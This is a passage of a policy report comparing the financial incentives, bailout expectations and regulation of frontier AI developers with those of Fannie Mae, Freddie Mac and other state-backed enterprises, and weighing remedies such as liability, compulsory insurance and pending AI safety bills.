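### OpenAI's commitments and other companies' debt

In a January 2026 letter, Warren put OpenAI's spending commitments, mostly for computing, at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. These included $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion at the end of 2025. Fortune reported that annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, still less than a third of that average.

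Warren estimated that OpenAI could fall $300 billion short of its computing costs even if it met its own forecasts. The calculation assumes $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, a total of $1.1 trillion. It leaves out 2026 and 2027, for which OpenAI forecast a combined $90 billion, and assumes no growth after 2030. But it also treats all revenue as available to pay for computing, although OpenAI has staff and other costs. The estimate shows how heavily OpenAI relies on growth and new investors, but it is not a reliable forecast of the shortfall.

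Forecasts of OpenAI's losses also vary widely. Lichtenberg cites internal documents that projected a total loss of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029. Warren cites a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025, an estimated net loss of $11.5 billion for the third quarter, and a forecast that OpenAI would use up more than $140 billion of cash between 2024 and 2029. The $44 billion figure was probably out of date by the time Lichtenberg used it.

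Anthropic looks less exposed. In May 2026 its annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion and it was on course for its first profitable quarter. In November it raised more than $107 billion by selling shares.

By November 2025, OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, while OpenAI itself had comparatively little debt. Warren says the partners' borrowing had weakened Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. If OpenAI stopped paying its partners for computing, its shareholders would lose first, but the partners might be unable to repay their loans. Some suppliers would also lose as investors. Microsoft sells OpenAI computing and owns about 27% of it, and the chipmaker Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI while selling it chips.

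The arrangement resembles the conduits of the German Landesbanken in that the debt behind a company's expansion is on other companies' books. But Sachsen LB had guaranteed its conduit's borrowing, while OpenAI is obliged to buy a service. If OpenAI failed, the builders could look for other customers, though perhaps at much lower prices.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had obligations of about 60 times their capital, while OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments is about 1.6 times its $852 billion valuation. OpenAI's owners therefore have far more to lose relative to its commitments. But the valuation reflects investors' hopes for the same growth that is supposed to pay for those commitments. If the growth failed to arrive, the valuation would fall just when the company needed it as a cushion against losses.

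### Signs of an implicit guarantee

Outsiders can look for signs that investors expect a rescue. The housing enterprises showed all of these signs except an official statement of support.

| Sign | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing costs below those of similar companies | About 0.4 percentage points lower | Hard to measure at OpenAI, which had little debt; better measured at the builders |
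| Credit rating raised because of expected support | Investors treated them as safer than their stand-alone rating of AA- | Again, a test mainly for the builders |
| Legal privileges | Treasury credit line, tax exemptions, special treatment of their debt | None for a particular developer; some tax breaks and loans for the industry |
| Official statements | The prospectuses denied any guarantee | Denials in November 2025, then less consistent remarks |

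Borrowing costs are the best of these tests, because lenders lose money if they are wrong. A fair comparison would set the borrowing costs of a builder that serves OpenAI against those of a builder with a similar balance sheet that serves ordinary business customers. The gap would also reflect lenders' views of OpenAI's prospects, so a researcher could look at 5 to 7 November 2025, when Friar suggested a backstop and officials then ruled one out. If lenders took the suggestion seriously, the builders' borrowing costs should have fallen and then risen again.

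AI companies' share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect a government rescue, because a rescue that protects lenders, like that of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, can still leave shareholders with almost nothing.

The evidence mostly suggests that AI developers lack the legal privileges of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which singled out those companies' debt as safe. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal help that the industry already receives, including tax breaks for data centres, direct investments, help with sales abroad and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. This help makes AI cheaper to build, but it does not single out any one developer's debt as safe.

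The official statements are harder to interpret. Sacks argued that others would replace a failed developer, which is a good reason not to rescue one company but doesn't justify letting several fail together. A few weeks after ruling out a bailout, he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can’t afford to go backwards." The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats this as a hint that the industry might ask for help. Investors could also read it as a sign that the government would support the whole sector in a crash.

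These signs suggest a possible guarantee of the industry as a whole rather than of any one company, which is weaker than the guarantee Fannie Mae had. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised so much money by selling shares, expecting a rescue would also distort their choices less than those of a heavily indebted builder.

### Whether the government would pay

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that a company can benefit from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes. He thinks politicians become reluctant to withdraw support from a company whose failure might crash the stock market, and investors and foreign governments feel safer signing large contracts with it. Leicht therefore thinks Friar's remark hurt OpenAI, because it prompted the White House to publicly deny that it would rescue the company, a possibility OpenAI had benefited from leaving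 vague. The damage may not last, since Fannie Mae's lenders ignored similar denials.

Leicht gives three reasons to doubt a bailout:

- Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value, as with the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would itself cast doubt on AI's strategic value.
- Other companies could take over the data centres, chips and staff, so less of real value would disappear than if a car factory closed.
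- AI is unpopular, and a bailout would be too.

The last reason is the weakest, because the government went ahead with the 2008 bailouts even though they were also unpopular. The argument about strategic value is also weaker than when Leicht wrote in late 2025, because the government now reviews powerful models before their release. A company can be important to national security and still go bankrupt, as USEC did. The government might treat an AI developer as it treated USEC, by paying for the capability without rescuing the investors.

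The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that the government should refuse a bailout because AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and because a technology company's collapse would not spread as a bank's does. The first claim has become less convincing over time. The second is stronger because OpenAI has no depositors to start a run, but it depends on who holds the data-centre debt. The decision to protect Fannie Mae's creditors also depended on who held the debt. The institute itself warns that lightly regulated lenders are heavily involved in AI and that poor disclosure hides the extent of the risk.

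In March 2026 eight American technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, compared with 15% for the top eight in the dot-com bubble. About 60% of Americans own shares, so a president facing a crash in these companies' shares would be under great pressure to act, even if a bailout were the wrong remedy.

*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), dated 20 November and issued by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, urges Democrats to commit in advance to denying the industry public money under any circumstances. Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026) reported the appeal while Nvidia's shares were falling. Such a promise could reduce expectations of a rescue, but lenders know that a later Congress could break it.

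In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) accept that the public would have an interest in keeping the companies going. They propose that the government take over the two developers if investors abandon them. National laboratories would do the research, and public utilities would run the computing. Executives and investors would get no generous exit, and staff would receive civil-service pay.

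This would spare taxpayers the cost of rescuing shareholders, but the two do not explain what would happen to the companies' creditors and suppliers. If the new agency honoured OpenAI's computing contracts, the data-centre builders and their lenders would be rescued in full, and lenders who expected this could safely finance more building now. Cancelling the contracts would avoid this problem but might leave the agency without the computing power it needed. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests that keeping the researchers would also be difficult, since many would have better-paid offers elsewhere.

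### Rescue after a disaster

A developer could also need public help because its technology caused a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the term "charity hazard" to this case, meaning the moral hazard that arises when people expect the government to pay for disasters without charging for the protection. For AI, this requires a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry it considers too important to lose. Trout thinks the disasters people have warned about, involving AI-assisted weapons and attacks on infrastructure, would meet the first condition, and that the second is becoming more likely.

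Charity hazard can arise without a bailout. The government might contain the damage, compensate victims, or give the developer cheap loans and contracts to help it recover. Each would spare the company a cost it had caused. Trout's brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that such help was quite limited. Even if the companies eventually repaid the government, they had relied on its emergency services and money.

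A disaster might instead lead to a crackdown. Trout notes that the more likely this seems, the less reason developers have to count on a rescue, and compares the prospect to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the whole nuclear industry. But the government could combine a rescue with a crackdown. Its 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rescued the creditors and punished the managers and shareholders. After an AI disaster, it might likewise support the data-centre lenders and punish the developer. Lenders would then have little reason to press the developer to be careful, though its owners would still have reason to be.

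Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each would then pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to inspect their precautions. The nuclear industry is a partial precedent. The Price-Anderson Act combined private insurance with a government promise to cover larger losses, and Congress later replaced much of that promise with a requirement that operators insure one another. Even so, operators did not create an effective safety body until after the Three Mile Island accident.

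The main difficulty is that the worst outcomes experts describe would cost far more than $20 billion, which is about the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover. Insurers also struggle to price dangers not yet identified. The government would still bear the largest losses, but the insurer would have its own money at stake and so a reason to check developers' precautions before an accident. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and would probably gain from such a requirement, although it did not fund the research.

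## Which failures could recur at AI developers, and what would prevent them

The enterprises in the earlier sections failed in six ways that could matter at AI developers. They kept subsidies meant for others, shifted risk onto the public, used their mission as political protection, outmatched a weak regulator, tied pay to figures that managers could influence, and loosened their standards to keep up with rivals. Compulsory insurance would address only some of these failures.

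In this section, a failure is "present" if it has already happened among AI developers or in how governments oversee them. It is "possible" if the conditions for it exist but nobody has shown that it has happened, and "unlikely" if a main condition is missing.

### Subsidy capture

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could keep much of their subsidy because it grew with every bond they sold, the government charged nothing for it, and they had too few rivals to force them to pass it on. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable subsidy. Tax breaks and loans for data centres help the whole industry, and competition should lead developers to pass some of that help on to customers through lower prices. AI developers are therefore unlikely to capture a subsidy in the same way for now.

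Something similar happened at OpenAI on a smaller scale. Donations to a charity helped pay for its early research, and the charity later gave up its claim to profits above the investors' caps in return for a larger stake. Investors have put in far more money than donors did, so it is hard to say how much of the value the charity should have kept.

Capture would become possible if the government began to guarantee loans for data centres. The best protection would be to make the guarantee explicit and charge for it. In the section on government support, guaranteeing a $10 billion loan cost the public an expected $540 million, so a fee of that size would remove the builder's subsidy. Sallie Mae's history suggests a fee can work, since the company gave up its federal charter soon after it had to pay one.

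Governments find it hard to set and collect a fee for their support. In 2008 the Treasury gained the right to charge Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for its support, but it never used it. A fee based on the near-zero risk that Stiglitz and colleagues estimated in 2002 would have raised almost nothing towards the rescue. For catastrophes caused by AI, there is no record of losses on which to base a fee.

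Trout has nevertheless suggested that the government sell AI developers insurance against disasters too large for private insurers, at a premium that reflects the risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares public compensation schemes for vaccines and nuclear power and asks what would justify a similar use of public money for AI, which does not clearly serve a public good in the same way. Charging developers for a guarantee is better than giving them one for free, but it does not justify offering the guarantee.

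### Risk shifting

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac operated with leverage of about 60 to 1, which their lenders accepted because they expected a government rescue. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares, so their owners cannot take risks mainly with lenders' money. The companies that build their data centres borrow far more, so their owners are more likely to shift risk onto others as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's did.

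An AI developer can also shift risk onto people who have never lent it anything. Suppose a developer is worth 1,000 and would gain 20 by releasing a model before it finishes its safety tests. Early release brings a 1% chance of an accident that does 10,000 of harm, and finishing the tests would remove that risk. The expected harm is 100, so the expected net loss to society is 80. But the developer cannot lose more than the 1,000 it is worth, so its expected loss from an accident is 10. That leaves it with an expected net gain of 10, so it releases the model early.

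If there is a 60% chance that the government would rescue the owners after an accident, their expected loss falls to 4, and they expect to come out 16 ahead. A rescue like the one in 2008, which protected lenders but wiped out most of the shareholders' money, would leave the owners' expected loss at 10.

Limited liability relieves the developer of 90 of the expected harm, and the chance of a rescue relieves it of another 6. Ending bailouts would therefore remove only a small part of the distortion. The prospect of a rescue changes the decision only if the developer stands to gain between 4 and 10 from early release. If it stands to gain more than 10 but less than 100, it will release the model early and society will lose, whether or not it expects a rescue.

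The developer's expected loss is 10 only if victims can make it pay. If they have a 40% chance of winning in court, the expected loss is 4, the same as with the 60% chance of rescue. Tran argues that opaque models and long supply chains make it hard for victims to prove who caused the harm, so weak liability law can have the same effect as a bailout.

Several proposals would make it easier for victims to win:

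- A model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability, which means that a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took care. It would also void contracts that push the cost onto others.
- The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue and restrict unfair limits on liability.
- A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
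- The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House have published as a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a customer who deliberately uses a model to build a weapon.

In the example, these laws could raise the developer's expected loss back to 10 but no higher, because it still has only 1,000 to lose.

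A capital requirement could go further, because the developer would wait if it had more than 2,000 at stake. But Trout doubts that holding cash would change much in practice, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in reserve.

Insurance works differently, because the developer pays up front for a loss that is unlikely to happen. Suppose the law requires the developer to insure against 2,000 of harm beyond what it could pay itself. If it releases early, a fair premium is 1% of 2,000, or 20, and its own expected loss adds 10. The total of 30 exceeds the gain of 20 from releasing early, so it finishes the tests.

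| | Developer's expected cost | Its expected result from early release |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | 100 | Loses 80 |
| Limited liability | 10 | Gains 10 |
| Limited liability and a 60% chance of rescue | 4 | Gains 16 |
| Limited liability and compulsory cover of 2,000 | 30 | Loses 10 |

In this example, any cover above 1,000 would be enough, although the harm is 10,000. But this works only if the insurer knows about the release and charges for it. If the premium is the same whether or not the developer finishes the tests, the developer still gains by releasing early.

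The available cover is also much too small. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, which is about 2% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. On the scale of the example, that is cover of about 23. The premium would be 0.23, which is too small by itself to deter a developer that stands to gain 20. If insurance helped, it would mainly be because insurers inspected developers' work and refused to cover careless developers.

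Experience with nuclear power supports this view of insurance. After the Three Mile Island accident, which their existing liability insurance had not prevented, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and an insurer owned by its policyholders. The insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections in setting premiums. Trout credits the arrangement with a large improvement in safety, though federal regulators also kept the power to revoke licences. Most existing insurance would not pay for an AI catastrophe, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

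AI developers could shift risk onto outsiders, but nobody has shown that one released a model because others would bear the harm. Developers are much richer than they were. Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt many AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic has since raised more than $107 billion by selling shares. Limited liability now matters mostly for the very largest harms. At OpenAI, the harm in the example would be about $8.5 trillion. But a developer's market value could collapse after a disaster, before victims collected anything.

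A public-benefit mission could also restrain a developer. In the example, a board would wait if it gave the harm to outsiders just over a ninth of the weight it gave the company's own money, and Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to give it that weight. But the board also has to estimate the danger correctly. If it put the chance of an accident at 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be 10, and even a board that gave that harm full weight would release the model. Trout expects founders in a young industry to be overconfident, and liability does little to correct an honest mistake.

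### The mission as political protection

Fannie Mae's mission protected it because home buyers, builders and lenders in every congressional district had a reason to defend the company. AI developers have no such constituency, since AI is unpopular with the public. Anthropic's mission did not stop the Pentagon from labelling the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and Anthropic also have rivals that would object to special treatment for either.

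AI developers have another argument of the same kind, that their success is the country's success. OpenAI asked the White House for public support by pointing to China's growth in power capacity, and Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical to national security and the economy. A company that makes this argument can present a safety rule as help for China, as Fannie Mae presented capital rules as a tax on home buyers, so this failure could recur.

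A public dividend could make it easier for AI developers to resist regulation. Under either Senator Sanders's fund or the one OpenAI proposed, millions of people would lose money when a regulator delayed a model, and they would be easier to mobilise than people whom the delay protects from a remote danger. The dividend might still be worth paying, but it would give developers a constituency similar to Fannie Mae's home buyers.

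Government favours for well-governed companies carry a similar risk. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested in 2024 that regulators could offer lighter rules or a preference in contracts to developers that adopt stronger governance, or could let only federally chartered companies develop AI. This would help cautious developers compete for capital and staff with companies that pursue only profit. It would also recreate much of the bargain behind the GSEs, in which a company receives privileges for its mission and then uses the mission to defend the privileges. The regulator could revoke a charter, but Fannie Mae's history suggests that it would hesitate once the country depended on the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that unusual corporate structures could give regulators a "false sense of security".

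To judge whether a mission deserves political credit, outsiders need to see the documents meant to enforce it. xAI's quiet change of status, Anthropic's unpublished trust agreement before its listing, and OpenAI's unpublished resolution on its safety committee all made that judgment harder. A law could require every developer that claims a public mission to publish such agreements and any later amendments.

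Some evidence suggests that these structures are worth checking and preserving. Foundations own many companies in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that such companies generally perform about as well as others, often with somewhat less risk. The evidence on their benefits to society is thinner, and probably few of them have faced commercial pressure as strong as that in AI. Publication would not make the mission binding, as it did not for Fannie Mae, whose charter was a public statute. But it would be easy and would make the mission harder to abandon quietly.

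### A weak regulator

OFHEO depended on Congress for yearly funding and on the companies it supervised, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for information. The federal government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has an even weaker legal position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and no statute requires a later secretary to keep it.

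AI developers already have a weak regulator, though state law adds a little oversight. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that California's law limits penalties to $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes at its current revenue.

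The White House has filled part of the gap informally. It reviews powerful models before release, and its task force on superintelligence has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This gives the president more immediate power than OFHEO had. But without a statute, a president can drop the reviews or use them to favour one company and punish another.

Developers' attitude to regulation is the most hopeful difference from the GSEs. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest AI companies' "clamoring for regulation". But a company can ask for regulation and still want to write the rules, as Fannie Mae did. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies,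 set binding standards.

Three bills in Congress would go some way towards this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone test advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and when:

- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet standards that the government sets.
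- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for the tests.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act fits the evidence best. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, while an evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs in June. Government evaluators also don't depend on the companies for business, as auditors whom companies pay do. KPMG, for example, approved Fannie Mae's 1998 accounts although it disagreed with them. A bill that the Washington Examiner describes would require the government to license auditors, which would reduce the problem, but the auditors would still want repeat business.

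In discussing one blueprint for frontier AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that an agency can enforce a requirement to pass safety tests only to the extent that it has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute adds that, with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

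The trade group NetChoice objects that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. That risk justifies strict confidentiality, but not forgoing audits, since bank examiners also see confidential records.

According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills gives the regulator funding that Congress cannot cut each year. OFHEO's history suggests that such funding matters as much as a regulator's legal powers. The FHFA received both, but only weeks before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

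The power to take control would be less useful at an AI developer than at Fannie Mae, whose main assets were mortgages. A regulator that took over OpenAI could secure its models and chips, but the staff might leave within days, as they threatened to do in 2023. An order to stop a model or protect it from theft would achieve more. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes an older bill that would bar companies from deploying an advanced system until it met safety criteria set by the Department of Energy.

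### The state as shareholder and regulator

Senator Warren fears that a government with shares in a developer would regulate it gently. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) gives an example from 1773, when the British government rescued the East India Company with a loan of £1.4 million. To help the company repay the loan, Parliament let it sell tea in the American colonies without paying duty in Britain, which undercut colonial merchants and helped to provoke the Boston Tea Party. The company's new governor-general in Bengal had to raise revenue to repay it, so the government's interest as a creditor shaped how the company ruled.

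The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes government intervention in markets, argues that even a passive government stake creates pressure. Managers want to please large shareholders and regulators, and the government would be both. The centre-right American Action Forum's *AI* adds that a government with directors at several rival developers could steer them all together. Antitrust law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors for this reason.

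This objection is weaker for safety than for prices. If the main danger is that developers race each other, a shareholder that wants all of them to slow down might be useful. But a shareholder also gains from faster growth, and Bill Pulte's overlapping roles at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give little reason to think that such a shareholder would choose caution.

A law could bar the federal government from holding shares in any company whose models it approves. That would rule out Sanders's fund, though the public could still share in the profits through taxes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that the government appoint one or a few directors or observers to developers' boards, which would give regulators information without a financial stake.

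A strict ban on government stakes would create a problem in an emergency, because taxpayers got something back for rescuing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac through the government's stake in them. An emergency exception would be sensible if it had a deadline, because the two companies' conservatorship was meant to be temporary and has lasted more than 18 years.

### Pay tied to the share price

Fannie Mae's managers earned large bonuses when earnings per share reached a target, and their own accounting decisions affected the earnings they reported. At AI developers, pay depends on results mainly through the shares that founders and employees own. Trout thinks managers in the industry probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

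Safety tests are the nearest equivalent to Fannie Mae's adjustable costs. The developer's own staff decide how to test a model and whether it has crossed a danger threshold. Finding that it has can delay the release and lower the share price. Trout cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after a release. Pay could cause such failures, but the reports do not show that it did. The incentive may also be weaker at Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and whose trustees have no financial stake.

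Companies could hold back pay for several years and cancel it if harm came to light. The delay would have to be long, since OFHEO published its findings on Fannie Mae's 1998 accounts only in 2004 and 2006. The form of the pay matters too, because shares that a manager cannot sell only give the manager the same incentive as the other owners. Suppose a manager owns 1% of the developer in the example, a holding worth 10. Early release adds 0.2 to the holding's value and brings an expected loss of 0.1, so the manager favours it. If the manager can sell the shares before any accident, the expected loss disappears. A rule against selling restores the loss, but the manager still favours early release.

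To make the manager wait, the company would also have to withhold more than 10 in cash, which the manager would lose after an accident. The cash must therefore be worth more than the manager's shares. That is feasible for many senior employees but not for Anthropic's founders, who each held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Other safeguards have to restrain the founders.

If only one company deferred pay, it might also lose staff to rivals that paid immediately. A rule for all developers would avoid this, but Hashim and colleagues mention no rule on pay in any of the three bills.

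### Standards loosened to keep up with rivals

Fannie Mae began to guarantee riskier loans after less careful competitors took much of its market. OpenAI and Anthropic face similar pressure, and both companies' safety policies reflect it. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This failure is already present, although OpenAI has not announced using its clause.

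AI developers have a better excuse for taking risks than Fannie Mae had. Fannie Mae could have kept its own guarantees sounder by refusing risky loans, but a pause by one AI developer may not make the public any safer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that for-profit companies can also attract more capital and hire away researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems.

Competition also weakens the remedies for risk shifting. If waiting would cost the developer in the example another 15 in lost customers, its gain from early release rises from 20 to 35, and it would need insurance cover of more than 2,500 before waiting became the better choice. A rule that made its rivals finish the same tests would remove most of the extra 15. This is the best argument for binding standards over voluntary ones.

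Even careful developers with good motives have a reason to want a common rule. If five developers independently judge whether a kind of model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Trout applies it to AI founders who sincerely believe that they are helping humanity. A shared review would reduce the risk, because one mistaken founder could no longer act alone.

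Nuclear operators began policing one another after Three Mile Island, when they realised that one company's accident could ruin all of them. Their inspection institute relied mostly on pressure from other operators. In one case it passed damaging information to the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer. The pressure would have been weaker if the regulator had not been able to revoke licences. AI developers would also need protection from antitrust law before they could set limits for one another.

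The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills that directly addresses the race. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The act has one Republican sponsor so far.

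American rules would not bind foreign developers, so a cautious United States could fall behind them, and a developer might move some of its work abroad. These risks are a weaker objection to testing and inspection, which take little time, than to a long pause. Tran doubts that governments will agree on binding rules while they see AI as an arms race.

State law remains the fallback, and some federal proposals would weaken it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. The Foundation for American Innovation reported that an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Hashim and colleagues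 found that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

The table brings together the six judgements and the remedies. Its last column covers only the three main bills.

| Failure | What produced it before | Main difference at AI developers | Judgement | Remedy | In the main bills? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy capture | A free subsidy that grew with the company, and few rivals | No guarantee for one developer's debt | Unlikely | An explicit guarantee with a fee, if there is to be one | No |
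| Risk shifting | Thin equity and lenders who expected a rescue | Owners have much more to lose, but victims bear harm above the company's value | Possible | Strict liability, with insurance and inspection | Liability in the SAFE AI Act; no insurance requirement |
| Mission as political protection | A popular benefit in every district | AI is unpopular, and developers have no charter | Possible | Published trust and control agreements | No |
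| Weak regulator | Yearly budget votes and dependence on the companies | Developers ask for regulation, and the White House can act without a statute | Present | Independent funding, power to halt models, no government shareholding | Power to block models in all three; no independent funding |
| Pay tied to results | Bonuses based on a figure that managers could adjust | Wealth mostly in shares, and founders have pledged to give away 80% at Anthropic | Possible | Pay held back for years | No |
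| Standards loosened to match rivals | Loss of market share to careless competitors | A pause by one company may not reduce the danger | Present | The same binding standards for every developer | Binding standards and limits on pace in the SAFE AI Act |

The bills focus on overseeing models and do little about the owners' incentives. That is a reasonable place to start, since a regulator that can block a release does not need to know why the company wanted it. But the less those incentives change, the harder the regulator will have to work and the more the companies will gain by weakening it.

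### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

The government could also try to prevent charity hazard by announcing that it will never rescue an AI developer or its lenders, but such statements have a poor record. The creditors of Fannie Mae and of the German Landesbanken were right not to believe them.

Before a crisis, a government gains from promising not to rescue a company, because lenders then have a reason to be careful. Once the crisis arrives, it is too late for lenders to be careful, and a rescue may cost less than letting the company fail. Lenders can foresee that the government will change its mind, so they discount the promise. Trout concludes that governments cannot credibly refuse to rescue an industry that the wider economy depends on. A statute forbidding rescues would help only a little, because Congress could quickly reverse it. In 2008 Congress authorised help for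 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac within weeks of the Treasury's request.

A government can more easily cut ties with a company when others can do its work. Others could do Sallie Mae's work but not USEC's, as the section on the two companies describes, and GAO recommended a written plan for replacing USEC.

The equivalent for an AI developer would be an advance plan for who would keep essential services running, protect the models from theft and take over the chips if the company failed. Regulators could also limit how much banks and insurers lend to data centre builders, and disclose those loans. Lenders would then have more reason to believe that the government could let a developer fail.

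Such a plan might suggest that the company is too important to lose. To avoid this, the plan should protect the services but leave creditors to bear their losses. A new operator could rent the data centres at the market price while the debts stayed with the old company. Creditors would lobby against that in a crisis, and they would have more influence if they included pension funds and banks.

If the government nevertheless introduced a temporary guarantee for data-centre loans, it should limit the total amount guaranteed from the start. Otherwise builders would have a reason to borrow heavily before the guarantee expired, as the Landesbanken did (see the section on German public banks).
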